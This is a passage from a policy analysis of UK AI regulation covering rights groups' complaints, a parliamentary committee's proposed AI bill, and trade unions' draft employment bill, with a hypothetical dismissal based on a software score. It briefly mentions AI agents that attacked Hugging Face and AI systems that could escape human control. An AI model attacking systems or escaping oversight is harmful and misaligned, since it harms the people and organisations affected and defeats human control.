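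Privacy International similarly argues that the government should treat AI as infrastructure that creates new dependencies. It also criticises ministers for continuing to promote AI despite the state's long record of failed IT projects. That record is a good reason to ask how a department would keep working without a particular supplier, though it does not justify keeping an old system that is failing.

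Stricter buying rules could also backfire by strengthening the largest suppliers, since Microsoft can afford an audit more easily than a company with ten employees. The state might avoid this by paying for some of the checks. The paper's foreword calls it a framework for action and not "a counsel of caution", which suggests that a hospital could still buy an American product if it met the conditions.

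### Who took part

Clifford gives suppliers and researchers many ways to influence policy. Officials would tell AI suppliers what the state needed, researchers and industry could propose new data sets for the National Data Library, and "sector champions" would write adoption plans with companies. Members of the public have far fewer ways to influence policy. Clifford asks the AI lead for each mission to consider "user needs from the outset", and wants the government to win local support for more AI Growth Zones.

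Neither helps a benefit claimant much. The user of a fraud tool is the investigator, not the claimant under investigation. Securing buy-in usually means winning support for something the government already wants to do.

*Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a submission by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), recommends a single framework for public and private AI in which affected groups have a role. Claimants, for example, could have told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how a delayed advance affects them, and officials might then have counted each wrong flag as a harm in itself.

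The government can reasonably defend how the plan came about. It was an independent report on growth, Clifford took evidence from at least one organisation outside government and the AI industry, and ministers answer to Parliament for what they do with it. That defence is weaker for the systems that departments build afterwards, because MPs rarely see the design of a fraud-detection tool before officials use it.

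Rights groups are also an imperfect substitute for affected people. The witnesses in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) include Big Brother Watch, Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and Glitch, a charity concerned with online abuse. These groups know much about how technology affects people, but claimants did not elect them, and a panel of claimants might have different priorities.

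### Nowhere obvious to complain

The plan makes no recommendation on complaints, appeals or compensation. Clifford's closest suggestion is that a central body should take on liability for the AI products it licenses, but ministers dropped the idea.

The human rights committee found that people often do not know when AI has influenced a decision about them. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) describes one of the committee's examples, in which workplace monitoring software leads to disciplinary action without proper grounds. The worker may have grounds for a data protection complaint to the ICO and an employment tribunal claim, but is unlikely to pursue either if they think their manager simply disliked them.

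Some areas also lack a regulator with a clear responsibility for AI. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports evidence from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who named employment, recruitment and parts of the public sector as gaps. Software in these areas can decide whether someone has an income.

Ministers can point to existing remedies in equality and data protection law for people harmed by decisions involving software, but the complaint that these people have no clear route to using them is harder to answer. People who do not know that software was used have no reason to exercise their rights, and the safeguards for automated decisions do not cover decisions that software only assists.

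### The human rights committee's report

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that existing law was not fit for purpose. British law applies to AI mainly when somebody uses it, so the user is responsible even if the fault lies in the design. An employer could be liable for a biased recruitment tool without knowing how the developer trained it.

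The committee called for a comprehensive AI bill with these main elements:

- A ban on some uses, such as subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data. The public would have a say on the details.
- Prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.
- A duty on designers, suppliers and users to check for unacceptable risks, with more demanding duties where the risk is greater.
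- A duty to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and to disclose where its data came from.
- A single independent body that could test systems, withdraw dangerous ones, punish companies and order remedies without prohibitive costs for the people affected.

The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, because a "human in the loop" does not prove that the human has real influence. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports the committee's concern that AI's confident tone could lead to unfair decisions.

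Existing regulators resisted the proposal for a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities connected with AI. In evidence on 4 February 2026, regulators said they preferred better coordination to one super-regulator and warned that new powers would not be enough without money, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, was frozen.

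Regulators have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, but they have a point about expertise. Ludlam and colleagues, who are lawyers, also doubt whether one body could understand AI in both healthcare and legal services. They add that AI products change constantly through updates, which is a particular problem for prior approval. A recruitment tool approved in March could behave differently by June.

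The case for a single place to complain is stronger than the case for a single regulator. The worker in the monitoring example should not have to know whether his problem falls under data protection, equality or employment law. A central body could take his complaint, find out whether AI played a part, and pass the case to the right specialist. This would remove much of the confusion without requiring one organisation to judge both cancer scans and job applications. The specialists would still need enough staff.

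### The government's reply

The government first responded by pointing to its security institute, which a spokesperson described as the best-resourced in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. But the institute, AISI, cannot provide a remedy to a rejected job applicant.

Ministers were expected to reply in full by 14 November. Late that month, Privacy International reported that the deadline had passed "with no commitments", which leaves it unclear whether ministers missed the deadline or replied without committing to anything. The group had joined others in writing to Burnham and Narayan about the continued failure to regulate AI on the basis of human rights. In TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, criticises the government for lacking urgency and argues that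 a wait-and-see approach means noticing risks too late.

Burnham did not propose a right to an explanation or an appeal on 30 November, and none of the guardrails that 10 Downing Street published would create one.

Britain has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first legally binding international agreement on AI. The committee asked for a timetable for ratifying it, and ECNL wanted the government to do so promptly. Burnham was meanwhile pursuing a new, non-binding agreement through the G20.

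### Why a frontier law would not be enough

A frontier law like the one Labour promised in 2024 would apply to the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A comprehensive law would also cover the suppliers that build products on those models, the organisations that use them, and simpler systems unrelated to frontier models. The table compares what each law might do about the groups' five complaints.

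| Complaint | Frontier law on testing and incidents | The human rights committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups suffer more from errors | Might reveal faults in an underlying model, but not in most products | Checks by designers, suppliers and users, with prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Personal data without adequate consent | Little or no effect | Disclosure of data sources and limits on profiling and biometrics, but no general right to refuse |
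| Dependence on a few companies | Little or no effect | Better information from suppliers, but no new competitors |
| Little say for affected people | No effect | Public consultation on which uses to ban |
| No clear route to redress | No effect for most people | Notice that AI is in use, and one body that can order a remedy |

DWP's fraud model is nowhere near the frontier, so it could wrongly flag some groups more often even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fully complied with a strict frontier law. The October 2025 witness made a similar objection about newer systems such as ChatGPT, expecting the promised bill to be too narrow to manage their effects.

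The groups also want regulators to intervene at a different point from supporters of a frontier law. The regulator proposed by the Commons business committee could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. In MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), the Open Rights Group proposes a watchdog, independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament, that could block the deployment of AI systems and require audits. It could presumably stop a council from using a tool to assess families even if the underlying model was safe to release.

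Some safety researchers still prefer a narrow law because an AI system that escaped human control could do damage that no appeal or compensation would repair. Only a handful of companies are likely to build such a system soon, and Parliament could pass a short bill about them more quickly than one that covers every employer and hospital. On this view, a dispute over recruitment software could delay protection against a much larger disaster.

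The rights groups can reply that AI is already harming people, whereas nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. They also have reason to fear that ministers would pass a frontier law, announce that they had regulated AI, and lose interest in further regulation. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm.

Parliament can pursue both a comprehensive AI bill and a narrow frontier law. The human rights committee's bill includes frontier rules, since the committee wanted to ban the development of AI that might escape effective human control and to make developers submit powerful new models to AISI. Sobel has also introduced a separate bill against superintelligence, so he evidently thinks a narrow measure is worth having even if the comprehensive one takes longer.

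Support for a comprehensive law extends beyond campaigners. Holmes (2026), the Conservative peer, argued in February that a voluntary approach limited to particular sectors was no longer acceptable and failed to make the most of AI's opportunities in Britain. He wanted a law based on principles and outcomes, which would be easier to apply to new technology but would leave companies less certain whether their products were legal.

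The order of legislation matters less for automated decisions, because ministers could already strengthen those rules through regulations under data protection law, without waiting for either bill. The committee asked them to use these powers to define meaningful human involvement and to give people enough information to challenge a decision. Such regulations could help a claimant whose caseworker had approved a computer's recommendation without reading her file, but they would not help someone whose data a company had used without asking.

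## Criticism from trade unions

Unlike benefit claimants wrongly flagged by software, who usually have to argue with the department alone, workers whose employers rely on faulty software may have a union to argue for them. British unions mostly accept that AI is coming into workplaces and could improve some jobs. They object that the action plan offers workers training but no say over how employers use AI and no new rights when it goes wrong.

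### What the plan offers workers

In his statement to the Commons, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle tied the plan to Labour's promise of "good jobs that put more money in working people's pockets". Clifford was more cautious in the government's published plan, writing that AI would replace some jobs, change many and create an unknown number, and that exactly how and when this would happen was unclear.

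His recommendations on skills are mainly about producing more AI specialists, through university courses, apprenticeships and a scholarship scheme. Only recommendation 19 is about everyone else. In it, he asks the government to give workers enough chances to retrain, and says it should learn from countries such as Singapore, which built a national website for AI skills. In its response, the UK government named unions as partners in assessing which skills the country needs and how people could acquire them, but gave them no part in deciding how an employer introduces AI.

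If AI assistants freed 20% of employees' time, the most Clifford suggests, a firm with 100 staff could produce 25% more with the same people, give everyone a four-day week on full pay, or do the same work with 80 people. He does not discuss who should choose between these options, which is the main issue for a union.

### The first responses

On the day of the launch, a policy officer at UNISON, the largest public service union, said that AI could "revolutionise the world of work" but that public services should not use it to cut corners, costs and human input. UNISON's *AI must be used to enhance public services, not replace workers* (2025) also asks for proper input from workers, so that ministers don't hear only from the big technology companies. The union was also worried about the public, and mentioned biased algorithms that secretly make decisions about people's welfare.

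Sharon Graham, general secretary of Unite, said Britain needed to embrace new technology but that AI should happen "with workers and not to workers". HR magazine's *Unite calls for workers to influence AI rollout* reported that her union had already negotiated technology agreements with many employers to protect jobs and pay. It wants many more, partly to prevent intensive surveillance in call centres and constant monitoring of lorry drivers in their cabs. Morning Star's *Starmer's AI bid risks a ‘race to the bottom for workers’* (2025) reported that unions and experts also warned about what would happen if workers had no say.

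Unite is "entirely opposed" to algorithms in recruitment and human resources because, it says, they increase racism, sexism and other bias. Some do, but human managers discriminate too, and a careful employer might use software to detect that discrimination. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which Unite and 47 other unions belong, would allow such software under strict conditions.

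### The TUC's draft bill

The TUC had published those conditions nine months before the action plan, in a draft bill of April 2024 written by two employment lawyers, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters. Their advisory committee included techUK, the Ada Lovelace Institute and MPs from several parties, though the policy is the TUC's alone. The bill did not have government backing and was meant to start a debate, according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*. Labour seemed friendly to the bill at the time. The Morning Star reported that Justin Madders, then the shadow employment minister, would speak at the launch. He became the minister for employment rights three months later, but the government did not adopt the bill.

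Most of the bill's duties apply to "high-risk" decisions about employees, other workers and jobseekers. Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) defines a decision as high-risk if it could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly serious effect, as dismissal clearly could. The bill covers any such decision "taken or supported by" an AI system, so an employer could not avoid it by having a manager approve the software's recommendation. It would therefore cover decisions that the safeguards in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 do not.

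An employer covered by the bill would have these main duties:

- **Assess the risks before using the system**, including risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights, and repeat the assessment every year.
- **Consult staff at least a month beforehand**, showing them the assessment and discussing how to remove any problems. The employer would also have to consult a recognised union, or elected representatives, "with a view to reaching agreement".
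- **Keep a register** of its high-risk systems that workers and jobseekers can read.
- **Explain a harmful decision** to the person affected, in writing and in plain language, within 28 days of a request.
- **Reconsider the decision** on request, through a trained person who has the power to change it.

None of this gives workers a veto, because the employer may go ahead if a month of talks ends without agreement. The bill does ban one practice outright: using software to infer people's emotions or attention from their faces, voices or movements when making a high-risk decision that harms them.

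Allen and Masters also included concessions to business. Ministers could relax many of the duties for employers with fewer than ten staff. The Act would normally start two years after Parliament passed it, and parts of it could be suspended in a sandbox supervised by the Information Commissioner. The unions had therefore proposed a sandbox before Clifford recommended one, though theirs would suspend new protections, while his central body could override existing rules.

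### A dismissal based on a score

Suppose a warehouse company buys software to plan the routes its staff walk when collecting goods, and later uses it to score how fast they work. A 58-year-old employee with 14 months' service scores below the target for three weeks, and in December 2026 her manager looks at the scores and dismisses her. She suspects the software marks older people down, but only the company has the figures.

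Under present law she can't bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal, because she lacks the required two years' service. If she had it, a tribunal would ask whether the company had acted reasonably, for instance by warning her and listening to her explanation, and a score alone would be a poor defence. She can claim age discrimination whatever her length of service, but she first has to show facts from which the tribunal could infer it, which is difficult without knowing how colleagues of other ages scored.

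Data protection law lets a worker ask for her own data, but its right to human intervention will not help her if her manager really considered her case.

Under the TUC's draft, a worker dismissed because of a score would have known about the scoring before it began. She could ask for an explanation and for a review by somebody with the power to reinstate her. She could also claim automatic unfair dismissal, which requires no minimum length of service, on the ground that the main reason was "unfair reliance" on a high-risk decision. The company would have to prove that its use of the score was fair. In some cases the tribunal could order it to keep paying her until the hearing.

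Her discrimination claim would become much stronger, because the company would lose unless it proved that neither it nor the software had discriminated. Employers would have reason to object, since a claimant would need very little initial evidence. The draft softens this rule with a defence for an employer that did not create or modify the software, audited it thoroughly for discrimination before use, and had safeguards in place afterwards. The warehouse could not use this defence, because it bought the software for planning routes and then used it for another purpose.

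The draft also has weaknesses from her point of view. An employer need not explain a decision or provide a human review if doing so is "not reasonably practicable". A company that bought software nobody could explain might therefore avoid both duties, if it could persuade a tribunal that the exception applied. If she were an agency worker, as many people in warehouses are, she would probably have the rights to an explanation and a review but not the new dismissal claim, which is only for employees. The draft also leaves blank the maximum compensation for breaking several of its main duties, so it is unclear how much a large employer could have to pay.

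### What people told pollsters

The TUC has often cited polls in support of its case.

| Poll | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the TUC, published April 2024 | Working adults in Britain | 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI |
| Poll cited by the TUC, April 2024 | Working adults | Over 70% opposed AI making decisions on hiring, firing, performance or bonuses |
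| CIPD, January 2025 | Over 1,500 people | Six in ten would trust AI to inform important decisions but not to make them |
| Survation for the TUC, July 2025 | 2,605 UK adults, online | 51% were concerned about the effect of AI and new technologies on their job; 50% wanted workers and unions to have an equal say with business |

The second result comes from *AI in the workplace*, a briefing on the draft bill by the law firm Reed Smith. The poll by the CIPD (2025), the professional body for people who work in human resources, is useful because the CIPD has less reason than the TUC to want a law. Most respondents accepted that AI could help with a decision if a person made it. This fits the right to human review well but is weaker support for the rest of the draft, which also puts duties on employers whose managers only consult the software.

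Half of the respondents to the Survation poll wanted workers to have a voice equal to business, just short of the majority the TUC reported. Only 17% were opposed, and the remaining third took neither side. The question was about "shaping the future of AI and technology in the UK", which is much broader than consultation in a single workplace, so the result can't be compared with the 69% from the year before. Concern about jobs was almost the same among Labour, Conservative and Reform voters, and rose to 62% among workers aged 25 to 34. Ministers of any party would therefore find it hard to dismiss this concern as a union preoccupation.

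According to *Workers and Machines #2*, published in early 2026 by the TUC newsletter WiredGov, a survey of 10,000 creative workers found that 99% said AI companies had copied their work without consent, and that one in three creative jobs had already gone because of generative AI. Equity, the performers' union, co-wrote the report. People who have lost work are more likely to answer a survey like this, and most of them can't know whether a company has copied their work. Employment statistics would be a better measure of job losses.

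### When AI replaces the worker

The draft bill mostly covers managers' use of AI to judge people and does much less for those whose jobs AI takes over. In 2025 TikTok announced more than 400 redundancies among its content moderators in London, citing AI and offshoring, a week before staff were due to vote on forming a union. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) has since supported two legal actions accusing the company of union-busting. If TikTok's executives decided on those cuts without the help of an AI system, the draft's duties would not apply. The moderators would have to rely on ordinary redundancy law, which requires employers to consult before making 20 or more people redundant at one workplace.

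By 2025 the TUC was asking for more than the draft bill. Its "worker first" strategy calls for a "digital dividend", which would give workers a share of AI's productivity gains through better pay, training, wider collective bargaining and seats on company boards. It also calls for better social security for people who have to change jobs, and for conditions on public spending on AI so that the money supports workers and does not pay for replacing them. A minister could put these conditions in a contract without an Act of Parliament, but it would be hard to word them to distinguish tools that help nurses from tools that lead hospitals to employ fewer of them.

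The same year, *Motion 67 AI and worker protection*, submitted to the TUC's annual Congress, condemned the government for delaying its bill to regulate AI and for refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Delegates also carried *C11 AI and the future world of work, including finance sector*, which recognises that AI offers opportunities for innovation and efficiency.

At the 2026 Congress in Brighton, delegates backed a call by journalists for a 6% windfall tax on technology giants to help pay for news, according to NUJ's *TUC Congress 2026* (2026). In a motion listed in TUC's *Congress 2026 Provisional Agenda* (2026), the CWU proposes strong worker protections, collective bargaining and democratic accountability over the development and use of AI. Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists, complains in another motion that the EU is deciding matters such as AI regulation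 without Britain taking part.

Equity asked for personality rights, which would let performers control and license digital copies of their voices, faces and bodies. It was particularly worried about companies that clone an actor's voice after a recording session and then sell the copy without asking or paying them. BroadwayWorld's *Equity Calls for Personality Rights for Performers Following Louise Haigh AI Comments* (2026) reports that Equity welcomed the "warm words" in Louise Haigh's speech to the Congress and hoped for a consultation before the end of the year.

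### The replies of government and employers

The government's main answer on workers' rights is the Employment Rights Act 2025, which deals with work in general. From 1 January 2027 an employee will need only six months' service to claim unfair dismissal, and the Act removes the cap on compensation. If the warehouse company had waited a few weeks, the woman it dismissed could have brought a claim. The Act also makes it easier for unions to enter workplaces and win recognition, which should help Unite negotiate more of its technology agreements.

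The Act gives nobody a right to an explanation of an automated score and does not require employers to test their software for bias. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to make employers consult and negotiate with unions or staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology, but the Act contains no such duty. Employers must already consult workers about the health and safety effects of new technology. That duty would cover a target so high that people hurt themselves trying to meet it, but probably not whether the target is fair.

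Ministers have been more willing to offer training. As Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall announced £20 million to help young people into work, along with an alliance to study how AI is changing entry-level jobs. Mike Clancy, Prospect's general secretary, co-chairs the alliance. Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say* quotes the TUC's Kate Bell, who called the announcements "tentative first steps" and asked for legal rights over how employers introduce AI. The TUC also got a place on a DSIT panel overseeing public-sector use of AI, about five months before Burnham abolished the department.

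In September 2026 the Chancellor restored the Union Learning Fund, which the Conservatives had scrapped in 2021. It pays for training that unions arrange at work. The TUC thinks the fund could reach about 180,000 workers a year, or roughly one in 190 people in work, if it matches its best results from the 2010s. Training may help a redundant moderator find another job, but it would not have helped the woman in the warehouse, who lost her job because of a number she could not check.

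Employers' bodies have been more welcoming than the unions. The CIPD said the plan could bring significant productivity gains and make jobs more fulfilling. It also advised employers to monitor AI and manage its risks, but employers can ignore this advice.

The economic case against new duties is that they would slow adoption, which would lower productivity and eventually wages. A month's consultation is a small delay for a system that a company will use for years. Another assessment for every software update would be a much greater burden, and the draft leaves it to later guidance to decide whether to require one. A firm with 15 staff would not qualify for the relief for very small employers and might give up on adopting a system. However, many of these systems already need a data protection impact assessment, so part of the work is not new.

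The point about wages also depends on workers receiving a share of what AI adds. They may if firms have to compete for staff, but a company that does the same work with fewer people could keep the savings. This is why the TUC wants bargaining as well as growth.

Some trade unionists make the opposite economic argument, that consulting workers makes AI more productive. In *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*, Shipton reports that Ceri Williams of TUC Cymru, the Welsh part of the TUC, says AI needs workers' input to deliver the promised productivity. This is plausible, since the people who do a job usually know where a new tool will fail. However, the report behind his claim came from a workshop where 20 union representatives discussed ideas such as a shorter working week, and a workshop can't show that firms do better when they consult workers.

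### Duties on employers and duties on developers

The TUC's draft bill would bind employers that use AI systems, while a frontier law of the kind Labour promised would bind the companies that train the models. A frontier law would probably not cover the warehouse's scoring software or DWP's fraud model, and testing a model could not reveal that the warehouse company had set an unfair target. Equally, an employment tribunal could not have stopped the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

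The draft does put some indirect pressure on developers. To use the audit defence, an employer must check for discrimination at every stage of the system's production, including how the developer gathered its training data and tested the model. A warehouse company can't do that for a frontier model without the developer's cooperation, which the draft does not require. Large employers might refuse to buy from a supplier that kept this information secret, which would give the supplier a commercial reason to disclose it. A small employer would have less bargaining power and could be liable for a fault it had no means of finding.

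Making the employer responsible is still sensible in most cases, because the employer chooses what to use the software for and the worker knows whom to sue. Requiring developers to give customers the information they need for an audit would make this fairer to small firms. Equity's members need something different, because the company that clones an actor's voice may never have employed her.
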